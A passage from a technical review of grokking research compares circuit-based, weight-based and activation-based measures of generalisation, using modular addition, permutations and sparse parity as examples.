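*The Clock and the Pizza* tested what determines which algorithm a network learns by blending ordinary attention with a constant version that treats all positions equally. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm. Architecture doesn't fully determine the algorithm, though, since after several tries a very wide network with fully ordinary attention also learned the pizza algorithm.

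Restricted loss can't distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms. As in the lookup-table example, keeping only the waves in a + b averages each logit over all pairs with the same sum. In a pure pizza network, the extra factor averages 2/π, so each wave keeps about 64% of its height and the weak spots disappear. Cross-entropy loss is convex, so averaging logits over pairs with the same correct answer cannot raise the average loss. A pizza network would therefore pass the logit ablation that Nanda and colleagues used to support their account of a clock. Restricted loss can still track the growth of a Fourier solution, but a low value is no evidence that the network multiplies its inputs. Showing that requires evidence from inside the network.

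A good fit can also be misleading. For single circles in the pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the logits, while the pizza formula explained 99%. A researcher who had never thought of the pizza algorithm might have taken the 75% as evidence that the network had learned the clock algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, had embeddings that counted as circular. The test required an almost perfect match to single waves, so some of the rejected networks probably failed narrowly. Others had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional curves, and the team left the algorithms of these networks for later study. These figures don't show how many of the networks would get a misleading result from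 restricted loss.

A more abstract description may cover both clocks and pizzas. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. In a pizza network with modulus 59, for example, neurons with frequency 15 that respond strongly to a number also do so to the numbers 4 above and below it, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups together single out one. A measure based on this description could apply to both kinds of network, but it wouldn't show how either one combines its inputs.

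### A dispute over permutations

Researchers have also disagreed about which circuit a network contains. In the permutation task, a network receives two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects (together called S5) and has to predict the result of applying one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that composing permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Rotation at one key frequency is a representation of modular addition, so the clock is a special case of this algorithm. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. It then computes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is largest for the correct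 answer.

Their main network relied on two representations. One records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, called the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Discarding the remaining variation lowered the loss by 70%, while removing the two representations instead raised it to 7.60, worse than the 4.79 from guessing uniformly. Restricted and excluded loss, built from these representations, divided training into the same three phases as in modular addition.

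*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup and reached a different conclusion. It found neurons that sort permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks such as "all permutations that put object 5 in position 1". In the paper's example, each of the two inputs contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron, and the contributions sum to zero if and only if the combined permutation is in that block. If the neuron fires, the permutation is therefore outside the block. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of object and position, are enough to identify any permutation.

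In their own ablations, Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. When they replaced the hidden neurons' ReLU activation with the absolute value, accuracy was perfect and the loss fell, as the coset account predicts. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simple even-or-odd case. In their view, the logits resemble traces because the number of cosets that two permutations share correlates with the trace.

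Two incompatible accounts had both passed ablation tests. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that each team had found a real property of the neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. In their account, the representation's matrices shuffle a small set of vectors, and each neuron reads one vector's position along a fixed direction. Any neuron that fits both earlier descriptions must have this form. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five vectors, and a minimal circuit needs 25 neurons. Another representation with matrices of the same size needs 100 neurons, so their account also explains why networks in the earlier work learned the standard representation more often than this one.

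Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. A program uses an explanation to build an idealised network, then calculates how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation misses something important, the guarantee will usually be poor. Across 100 networks trained on S5, the coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% every time. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but 0% for about half. All 100 networks fitted both of the earlier descriptions, so a network can fit a description without being fully explained by it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor guarantee is weaker evidence than a good one, because the proof itself may set the minimum too low.

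They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm as described, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. So in this setting, an intervention can provide strong evidence against an explanation if it fails, but only weak evidence for it if it succeeds.

This dispute has little effect on restricted loss on S5, because that measure depends on the form of the logits, which should resemble traces under both accounts. Measures based on individual neurons depend more on the details of the mechanism. Stander and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's response varied within cosets relative to its overall variation. In the network they plotted, the median of this relative variation dropped abruptly as held-out loss became small. In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied, restricted loss began falling before the transition.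 The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but the choice of measure could affect how gradual the same learning process looks.

### Finding a small subnetwork in parity

Some researchers identify a circuit by its neurons without first working out its algorithm. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied sparse parity with 40 inputs, three of them relevant, in a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. They removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until any further removal would change the network's predictions. Before the transition, only a large, dense subnetwork could reproduce those predictions. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three runs and eight in the other two.

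These numbers match two known ways of computing parity from three inputs, one with six neurons and one with eight. Merrill and colleagues suggest that their networks use variants of them, though a neuron count alone is weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the five runs produced it, so a measure designed to detect the smallest circuit would have tested for one that none of these networks learned.

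They also traced the final neurons back through training. Their weights were about the same size as other neurons' until shortly before the transition, when they began to grow rapidly. The final neurons began to reproduce the full network's predictions only at the transition, as the rest of the network lost influence. In Nanda's modular-addition network, by contrast, the circuit formed well before the transition. A measure built from the finished circuit therefore won't necessarily show progress long before the transition.

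Merrill and colleagues also found a simpler kind of generalisation that a Fourier measure could miss, because it doesn't require the Fourier circuit. Before the main transition in modular addition, their two-layer transformers answered some held-out pairs correctly. Accuracy matched the share of held-out pairs whose reversed version was in the training set, which suggests that the networks had learned that a + b equals b + a.

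### Computing the target before training

For some tasks, researchers can work out before training where a circuit should appear. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) does this for S5 using the symmetries of the task. It shows that only certain subspaces (sets of directions in the embeddings) respect those symmetries. The smallest of these that still distinguish all the permutations are two subspaces, each with 16 of the 120 available dimensions.

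Their measure, alignment, is the share of the embedding's squared size that lies in the chosen subspace. It starts at about 0.13 by chance and rises well before held-out accuracy does. Researchers can compute it during training because the formula doesn't require a finished network. Jeong and colleagues also have causal evidence. Rotating the embeddings towards the target at step 5,000 shortened the delay before generalisation by a factor of about 2.2. In a separate experiment, they rotated the starting embeddings towards a random subspace of the same size, and the delay didn't change.

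Even so, low alignment doesn't prove that a network has failed to learn. Median alignment across 20 runs was 0.905 at the end of training, but eight runs were between 0.33 and 0.58 and still generalised fully. All 20 runs favoured the same candidate, though the team could make networks favour the other with a small initial push. Chughtai and colleagues, using their own training settings, found that which representations networks learned, and how many, varied across 50 seeds.

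Modular addition has even more candidates by the same reasoning, 56 equally small ones, because each of the 56 frequencies can distinguish all 113 numbers by itself. We know from symmetry to look for Fourier waves, but symmetry doesn't determine which ones a particular run will use. The method also requires a task with a group structure that the network can access directly. When Jeong and colleagues placed an ordinary encoder in front of the network, their target worked no better than a random subspace.

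### Four checks

The best reply to the problem of differing circuits is to build a measure for a class of algorithms and then use ablation to test whether the named circuit accounts for a given network's performance. Restricted loss already works this way if researchers refit its frequencies for each run, because it covers both clocks and pizzas. The cost is that a broader measure says less about the exact computation. The checks follow a natural order:

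1. **Fit the circuit on the final checkpoint.** Find the frequencies, representations or neurons separately for each run. If the claim concerns a particular algorithm, compare it with known alternatives. In modular addition, this means calculating gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance as well as finding the frequencies.

2. **Ablate in both directions.** Remove the proposed circuit, then everything else, and include a control with random components of the same size. Since pizzas can pass a test designed with clocks in mind, the ablation should target the step in dispute, such as the multiplication, as well as the logits.

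3. **Measure the unexplained remainder.** Report how much of the network's behaviour the circuit fails to reproduce, even if the ablation looks successful. For transformers adding modulo 113, Chughtai and colleagues report an average test loss of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ but an average restricted loss of 0.021. Modulo 118, the figures are 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.26. These restricted losses are far below the loss from guessing, so the circuit does most of the work, but something outside the measured part contributes too. The averages cover only four seeds, and one poorly explained network could account for much of the gap.

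4. **Repeat over seeds and architectures.** Report the share of successful runs that contain the circuit, including the runs that don't fit. A study that drops non-circular networks before calculating its averages can't show how often a circular measure would fail. Changes in width or attention deserve particular care because they can change the algorithm.

A network that passes all four checks at the end of training may have used a different algorithm earlier. Zhong and colleagues plotted one network with ordinary attention in which a pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded. If a circuit-based measure stays flat while a general measure changes, it's worth repeating the first three checks on intermediate checkpoints before concluding that the network wasn't learning anything.

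## Measures computed from the weights

Measures computed from a checkpoint's weights need no known circuit, so researchers don't have to refit them for each run.

Most of these measures are based on the idea that a network following a rule can be simpler than one that has memorised its examples. Memorising 20% of the sums modulo 113 means storing 2,554 answers of about 6.8 bits each, or some 17,400 bits, whereas the rule fits in a line of code. Depending on the measure, "simple" can mean small weights, few independent directions, a small compressed file, or a loss that barely changes when the weights change.

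### Weight norm

The weight norm is the length of the list of all the weights, treated as one long vector:

‖w‖ = √(Σ w_i²).

The L2 norm of the weights can be computed in one pass over them, without any data. Many papers report its square. The rationale for using the norm is that, under weight decay, weights stay large only where shrinking them would increase the training loss.

The difficulty is that the size of the weights and the function they compute are only loosely connected. Take a unit with a single input x. It multiplies x by a weight w, replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU operation), and multiplies by a second weight v:

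f(x) = v · max(0, w·x).

The weights (3, 3) and (1, 9) both give an output of 9x for every positive x and 0 otherwise, but their squared norms are 9 + 9 = 18 and 1 + 81 = 82. A weight measure can change while the function stays the same, so a change in the measure isn't enough to show that the network has learned anything.

Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size and so cancel the overall scale of the weights before them. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) points out that weight decay can shrink the norm of such weights, and so change the effective learning rate, without directly simplifying the function the network computes.

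### The case for the norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued that the norm of the weights explains grokking. They trained networks at many different norms, holding each norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step. Plotted against the norm, training loss was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. Test loss was U-shaped and lowest in a middle range that they call the Goldilocks zone.

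On this account, a network that starts with too large a norm soon fits its training data, and the training loss then gives it almost no reason to move. Only weight decay still pulls it towards the Goldilocks zone. If the norm shrinks exponentially from w₀ to the zone's value w_c under weight decay γ, the time this takes is

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ,

so halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

Liu and colleagues first tested this on a small network trained to imitate another. When its starting weights were half the usual size, the network generalised quickly regardless of weight decay. At double the usual size, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and generalised sooner with more. The time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it.

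They then produced delayed generalisation on ordinary data by shrinking the training set and enlarging the starting weights. It appeared on 1,000 MNIST digits and, more weakly, on 1,000 IMDb film reviews, where the network fitted its training data within 100 steps but began to generalise only at around step 1,000. It also appeared in a network that predicted a property of molecules from the QM9 dataset. That run used no weight decay, so something else in training must have had the effect that weight decay usually has.

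The strongest evidence comes from an intervention on modular addition. In a normal run of Nanda's setup, the weight norm rose while the network memorised, then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. When Liu and colleagues started the network at 0.8 times the usual norm and held it there, training and test accuracy rose together, and the delay before generalisation largely disappeared.

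The simple formula can't account for the length of the plateau on this task, though. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, decay alone would halve every weight in about 700 steps, but the plateau lasts for thousands. In a fuller account, weight decay soon brings the network to the edge of the region where training loss is low. The gradient then pushes back against the decay, so the network drifts slowly along that edge until its internal representation of the numbers is good enough to generalise. The total time is still proportional to 1/γ, which fits the measurements over roughly two orders of magnitude.

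### Grokking with a rising norm

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, tested whether the norm has to fall. He kept the MNIST setup, with a three-layer network, 1,000 training images, 1,000 test images and starting weights at eight times the usual size. He then changed the loss to reward larger weights:

L′ = L − δ Σ w², with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Even a δ this small matters because AdamW, the training method he used, divides each gradient by its recent size plus a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸. Once the ordinary gradients have nearly vanished, that division magnifies the outward push to about four times the strength of his weight decay. The norm therefore kept rising, and test accuracy still improved long after the network had fitted its training data.

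So delayed generalisation doesn't require a falling norm, which fits the earlier result by Kumar and colleagues. Golechha also claims to have proved that weight norms do not cause grokking, but this doesn't follow. Liu and colleagues largely removed the delay by changing the norm directly, and a factor can control the timing under one training recipe without being necessary under every one.

The experiment is also small. Golechha found δ by manual search and reports no repeats with other random seeds. The paper's text describes a cross-entropy loss, but its table of settings lists mean squared error. Golechha presented the work as a workshop poster, a format suited to early results. Such MNIST runs also may not resemble modular addition, since Chou and colleagues found that the network's representation of the digits got worse during the plateau.

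Golechha proposed three measures to replace the norm, two of which need inputs as well as weights. Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's activations that fall below a threshold τ, averaged over the training examples:

S = (1/Dn) Σ_i Σ_j 1[a_ij < τ],

where D is the number of examples, n is the number of neurons, and the bracket counts 1 when activation j on example i is below τ. Approximate local circuit complexity compares the network's output probabilities before and after setting a random 10% of a layer's weights to zero. The comparison uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Despite its name, this measure doesn't locate a circuit. It records how sensitive the outputs are to damage.

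Absolute weight entropy needs only the weights, and one pass over them:

H(W) = −Σ |w_ij| ln|w_ij|.

In both MNIST runs, one with falling weight norm and one with rising weight norm, sparsity levelled off just before test accuracy rose. Weight entropy stayed constant during overfitting and dropped sharply when the network generalised. Golechha takes the drop to mean that the network had concentrated its weights on fewer important connections. He also shows one run on IMDb reviews. He writes that the measures can "predict generalization", but he didn't use them to forecast any run.

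The absolute weights in the entropy formula do not add up to 1, so H(W) depends on their scale. For weights spread evenly between −a and a, Golechha derives an average contribution of a/4 − (a/2) ln a per weight, which is largest at a ≈ 0.61. With the usual PyTorch starting weights multiplied by eight, a layer with 200 inputs has a ≈ 0.57, close to the maximum. Halving every weight in a 200 × 200 layer with these weights would lower the entropy from about 12,100 to 10,000, and doubling every weight would lower it to about 8,500. The axes of Golechha's plots cover a similar range, 9,000 to 12,000 in one run and 8,000 to 12,000 in the other. Training doesn't scale all weights equally, so this may not explain his curves, but H(W) can fall when the weights grow or shrink, even if they don't become more concentrated.

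### Effective rank

Effective rank is a count of the independent directions that a weight matrix uses. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into such directions and gives each a strength, its singular value σ_i. Dividing each by their total gives shares that add up to 1, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j, effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

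*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) credits this formula to Roy and Vetterli. Computing it requires no data, only one decomposition per matrix. The compute needed is trivial for the networks in grokking experiments, but for square matrices it grows with the cube of the width.

A matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) has four equal shares, an entropy of ln 4 and an effective rank of 4. For (10, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13, the entropy is 0.79, and the effective rank is about 2.2. Multiplying either matrix by a constant doesn't change its entropy or effective rank, because the constant cancels in the shares, so uniform shrinkage by weight decay can't lower the effective rank.

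Rescaling individual neurons can change the effective rank of a network's weight matrices without changing the function it computes. Suppose two ReLU neurons have separate inputs and outputs, and each has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 3. Both weight matrices have singular values (3, 3) and effective rank 2. Changing the first neuron's incoming weight to 1 and its outgoing weight to 9 preserves the function, but the singular values become (3, 1) and (9, 3), and both effective ranks fall to about 1.75.

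Papers also use the name for different formulas. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) squares the singular values before computing the shares, which gives 1.2 instead of 2.2 for (10, 1, 1, 1). *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the exponential and divides the entropy by the matrix's ordinary rank to compare layers. As written, this formula gives a matrix with equal singular values a score of 0.35 at rank 4 and 0.04 at rank 128, so it doesn't compare layers of different sizes fairly. Dividing the exponential version by the rank would give 1 in both cases.

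Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition under four conditions and tracked the singular values of its weight matrices.

| Share of pairs used for training | Weight decay | Generalisation | Weight matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | None during the run | No low-rank solution |
| 30% | 1 | Sudden, after a plateau | Become low-rank as held-out loss drops |
| 70% | None | Gradual | Become low-rank |
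| 90% | None | Without a long delay | Low-rank from early in training |

They report that held-out loss drops at the same time as low-rank solutions appear across all the weight matrices. Truong disputes the timing, having found that the embedding's rank in small networks settled at least 10,000 steps after generalisation. The link between low rank and generalisation does not depend on the timing. The 90% condition is the best evidence for the link, because it shows that the link isn't merely a side effect of weight decay. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern for grokking in image classification.

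Low rank is expected in modular addition, because Nanda's network needed only ten directions between its hidden neurons and its logits. Yunis and colleagues acknowledge that their observation follows from that finding. Their results on larger networks are more informative. In image classifiers, an image generator, a speech recogniser and language models, effective rank tended to fall during training, and stronger weight decay lowered it further. The fall was less marked than in grokking, and these networks showed no sudden transition. Networks that had to memorise random labels ended up with much higher rank than networks trained on the true labels. Effective rank can therefore distinguish memorising from generalising networks in these comparisons, but Yunis and colleagues didn't test whether changing the rank directly would affect generalisation.

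### Compressing the weights

A low-rank network can contain a great deal of detail, and small weights can still encode information in their later digits. DeMoss and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight, which can hold about log(λ/δ) of information if it ranges up to λ and matters down to a precision of δ. Halving the range removes one bit, but a tenfold increase in precision adds 3.3 bits. They therefore measure complexity by how small a file can hold the network.

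The theory behind this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Nobody can compute it in general, but any compressed file gives an upper bound. Compressing the raw weights is of little use, because most of their digits are noise left over from the random start and from training. In the experiments by DeMoss and colleagues, the size of such a file hardly changed during training. Their method first discards whatever the training loss doesn't depend on:

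1. In each weight matrix, keep the largest singular values until they make up a share τ of the total. Store the result as separate directions if that takes fewer numbers than the matrix itself.
2. Round all the stored numbers to multiples of a step size Δ.
3. Compute the training loss of the simplified network, and reject it if the loss has changed by ε or more.
4. Compress an accepted network with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and record the size.
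5. Repeat with other values of τ and Δ, guided by the earlier results, and keep the smallest file.

For a 128 × 512 matrix that uses ten directions, step 1 alone replaces 65,536 numbers with about 6,400. Every attempt requires a pass over the training data and a round of compression, so this measure takes far more compute per checkpoint than effective rank does.

DeMoss and colleagues applied the method to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six seeds for each. In networks trained with regularisation (training rules that favour simple solutions), complexity rose during memorisation and fell during generalisation. Networks trained without it never generalised, and their complexity stayed high. They set ε to 1, a generous tolerance, since a loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct answer, whereas the original network is almost certain.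 Complexity still rose and fell at other tolerances.

The quality of the compression mattered more. Rounding without the low-rank step produced files about twice as large. The pattern also disappeared in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. A flat curve may therefore mean the compressor failed to capture the structure.

The paper's main results come from networks trained with its own regulariser, which penalises the entropy used to compute effective rank and adds noise to the weights so that the network can't rely on their least significant digits. The compression method removes the same two kinds of detail, so the regulariser itself causes part of the fall in file size. The regulariser caused grokking, which is better causal evidence than a correlation, but it combines a rank penalty, noise and weight decay, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect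 of any one of them.

They also connect complexity to a bound on how far test error can exceed training error. The bound grows with the length of the compressed network. None of their networks compressed enough for the bound to guarantee anything, which they attribute to large networks and a small dataset.

*Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) handles changes of scale in another way. It sorts each layer's weights into four equal groups by value, cuts the resulting grid into 4 × 4 blocks, and adds up estimates of the blocks' complexity. Multiplying a layer by a positive constant leaves every weight in its group, so the total doesn't change. In a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97, the total fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalise. However, the total depends on the order of the neurons, so shuffling hidden neurons along with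 their connections can change it even though the network still computes the same function.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures how much room the weights have to move before the loss rises. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a minimum w* of the loss and consider all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is less than ε above it. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V(ε) of this set, usually in proportion to a power of ε:

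V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the LLC, though the full definition allows an additional logarithmic factor. Halving the permitted error ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so describing the weights then takes λ more bits. A low value means that many weight settings work almost equally well. Researchers call such a minimum degenerate and the network simple.

For a round bowl, with loss w₁² + w₂², the permitted region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. A bowl with d weights has λ = d/2. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is flat along both axes, Lau and colleagues give λ = 1/4.

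For the ReLU unit from earlier, suppose the target function is 9x, so that for positive weights the loss is proportional to (wv − 9)². The loss is zero along the curve wv = 9 and rises away from it, so the permitted region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The LLC is therefore λ = 1/2 at both (3, 3) and (1, 9), although the norm differs between the two points. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave the LLC unchanged.

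Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a real network, so they estimate λ by sampling:

1. Start from the checkpoint w* and its loss L(w*) on the n training examples.
2. Take many small random steps. Each combines a gradient from a batch of training examples, a pull back towards w* of strength γ, and random noise. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD.
3. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
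4. Subtract L(w*) and multiply by n/ln n:

λ̂ = (n/ln n) · (average sampled loss − L(w*)).

Nanda's experiment has 3,831 training pairs, so n/ln n is about 464. If the sampled networks had an average loss 0.1 above the checkpoint's, the LLC estimate would be about 46. Each sampling step takes roughly as much compute as an ordinary training step, so a curve over a hundred checkpoints can require a lot of compute. The method also needs the training data, so someone who has only a published set of weights can compute the norm and effective rank but not the LLC.

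The choice of γ also matters because, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains, the samples must spread far enough to cover the region around the minimum without reaching neighbouring minima. Because the pull and the noise act on the weights in their original coordinates, estimates for (3, 3) and (1, 9) can differ even though the true values agree.

The local learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. If the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, the estimate can be negative. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) acknowledges this problem but still applies the estimator throughout training, citing earlier work in which it gave reliable results.

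Lau and colleagues found that the LLC estimates agreed well with exact theoretical values in linear networks with up to 100 million weights. They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the small photographs in CIFAR10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each update into the next) all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Most of these runs reached a training loss near zero, so the estimate distinguished networks with nearly the same training loss.

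Learning doesn't always lower the LLC, however. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a tiny network that has to represent six features in two dimensions. Arranging five of them in a pentagon gives an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069, while arranging all six in a hexagon gives an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. Representing the sixth feature constrains two more weights and a bias, each of which adds one half to the LLC. The better solution is more complex, so a researcher who expects progress to lower the LLC would misread this improvement.

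### Interpreting a change

The measures differ in how much compute they take and in whether they can change when a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights change but its function does not.

| Measure | Data needed | Main cost per checkpoint | Affected by rescaling a neuron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | None | One pass over the weights | Yes |
| Absolute weight entropy | None | One pass over the weights | Yes |
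| Effective rank | None | One decomposition per matrix | Yes, but not by scaling a whole matrix |
| Compressed size | Training examples | Many rounds of simplifying, testing and compressing | Yes |
| LLC | Training examples | Many training-like steps | Not in theory, though estimates can be |

A fall in effective rank or compressed size is reasonable evidence that a network has become more compressible, and a clear turn in the curve while training accuracy stays at 100% can reveal a change of regime that isn't visible in the accuracy. Combining measures helps to rule out changes of scale. If the norm falls but the effective rank and the quartile-based complexity don't change, a change of scale is the most likely explanation.

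Comparisons between architectures need more care because a larger network has a larger norm simply by having more weights, and the highest possible effective rank depends on the size of the matrix. Compressed size and the LLC have units that don't depend on the architecture, but comparing them is fair only when the networks have the same training data and loss. Compressed sizes also need to be measured at the same tolerance, and LLC estimates need carefully tuned sampling.

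None of these measures can identify the rule a network has learned. Clock and pizza networks both use a few Fourier frequencies, so a low rank is compatible with either, and DeMoss and colleagues note that networks can be simple in different ways. A network can also be simple because it has failed to learn. One with all its weights at zero has the smallest possible norm and compresses to almost nothing, so a fall in these measures means little unless the training loss has stayed low.

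Even when training loss is low, the simple solution may not be the intended one. Suppose that every handwritten 3 in a training set has a red background and every 8 a blue one. A network that uses only the colour can fit the data with fewer directions and a smaller file than one that recognises the shapes. Its weight measures would resemble those of a network that generalises, but it would classify a blue 3 as an 8.

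## Measures computed from activations and outputs

Activations show what a network does with particular inputs, so measures computed from them can reveal a shortcut that the size and rank of the weights don't. But the inputs have to include a case that exposes the shortcut. In the network that sorts digits by colour, activations on the training images would separate 3s from 8s perfectly, but a blue 3 would produce activations like those for an 8.

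### Counting directions in the activations

Activation sparsity counts inactive neurons one at a time, whereas PCA effective dimension counts the directions in which a whole layer varies. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the activations for a set of inputs, finds the directions along which they vary most, and gives the variance λ_j along each one. Researchers turn these variances into a count in several ways. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) takes the smallest number of directions that together account for 99% of the variance. *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026) reports the participation ratio,

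(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²,

and also applies the effective-rank formula to the variances. For variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the 99% rule gives 4, the participation ratio 1.6 and the effective rank 2.2, so a reported dimension means little without its formula.

The choice of inputs can matter even more. Suppose the last hidden layer of an ideal modular-addition network contains only the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b) for five key frequencies, all equally strong. Each of the three formulas gives a dimension of 10 over all 12,769 pairs, but the activations don't vary at all over the pairs that sum to 7. The number of inputs also limits the measured dimension. The continual-learning experiment uses 12 inputs, so its activations can vary in at most 11 directions.

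It also matters when a measure is taken. Truong cites work by Brown and colleagues in which the dimension of the last layer's activations rose as generalisation began, then fell. Truong found a similar peak in the effective rank of the embedding, whose rows are a network's first activations. Two of his runs had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 at the transition. After much longer training, the first was still at 42, while the second had fallen to 12. The first run never fully generalised, but its rank at the transition did not distinguish it from the second.

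### O-information

PCA effective dimension doesn't show whether neurons duplicate each other's information or carry it jointly. Clauw and colleagues use O-information for this. For n variables Z_1 to Z_n, it is

Ω = (n − 2)·H(Z) + Σ_j [H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j)],

where H is entropy, the average amount of information in a variable or group of variables. A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative one that synergy does.

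For three copies of one fair coin toss, each copy, each pair and the whole group have an entropy of 1 bit, so Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. For two separate fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match, each variable has 1 bit of entropy, while each pair and the whole group have 2 bits, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. Any two of these variables are independent, but together they determine the third. With only two variables Ω is always zero, so synergy and redundancy in this sense require at least three.

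Clauw and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 40% of the 9,409 sums modulo 97, with five random seeds per setting. They computed the measure as follows:

1. Record the activations of the 250 hidden neurons.
2. Group neurons that respond similarly into ten clusters.
3. Compute Ω for every combination of two or more clusters, 1,013 in all.
4. Take the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

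Entropy is hard to estimate for continuous activations, so it is estimated with a Gaussian copula. This method replaces each variable's values with their ranks, maps the ranks onto a normal distribution, and treats the variables as jointly normal. The entropy then has a simple formula, but the formula depends only on the correlations between pairs of variables.

Clauw and colleagues argue that pairwise metrics cannot capture the collective interactions behind grokking, yet their estimates come entirely from pairwise correlations. This is a serious restriction for a measure of collective behaviour. Suppose two neurons have independent, normally distributed activations, and a third has a random size but takes the sign of their product. This is sparse parity with two relevant positions. All three pairs are uncorrelated, so the estimator gives Ω = 0, although the true value is −1 bit. The estimator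 can detect other kinds of synergy, such as a neuron whose activation is roughly the sum of two independent ones. A low synergy estimate may therefore mean that the neurons combine in a way the estimator can't detect.

With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy and redundancy changed as follows:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls |
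| Divergence | Falls | Falls |
| Delayed emergence | Rises quickly | Rises quickly |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises |

Held-out loss peaked during emergence and had a smaller peak during divergence, while held-out accuracy rose during decoupling. Clauw and colleagues interpret the three phases, in order, as a failed combination of features, a successful one, and the removal of combinations that were no longer needed. The phases depend on the training setup. At a weight decay of 2, synergy peaked higher and decoupling followed immediately. When they instead multiplied the starting weights by eight, fixed the norm and used no weight decay, redundancy dropped first and synergy rose only later.

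To test whether the synergistic neurons matter, they also took the most synergistic group from the emergence phase, set all other neurons to zero, and trained the group by itself. At a weight decay of 2, the group generalised in fewer epochs than the full network. However, they acknowledge that in the runs with a clear emergence phase, the neurons outside the group did not perform very differently. The result may show only that a smaller network can learn the task, and a comparison with random groups of the same size would help settle this.

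### Local complexity

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) measure local complexity, the number of folds a network's function has near a given input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its function consists of flat pieces joined along folds, and each neuron creates a fold where its input crosses zero. To estimate the number of folds, they step a distance r forwards and backwards from the given input along P random perpendicular directions, then count the neurons whose input is positive at some of these points and negative at others. They usually set P = 25 and r = 0.005, which gives 50 points around each of about 1,000 inputs. The measure needs no labels, and rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't affect it, because the signs stay the same.

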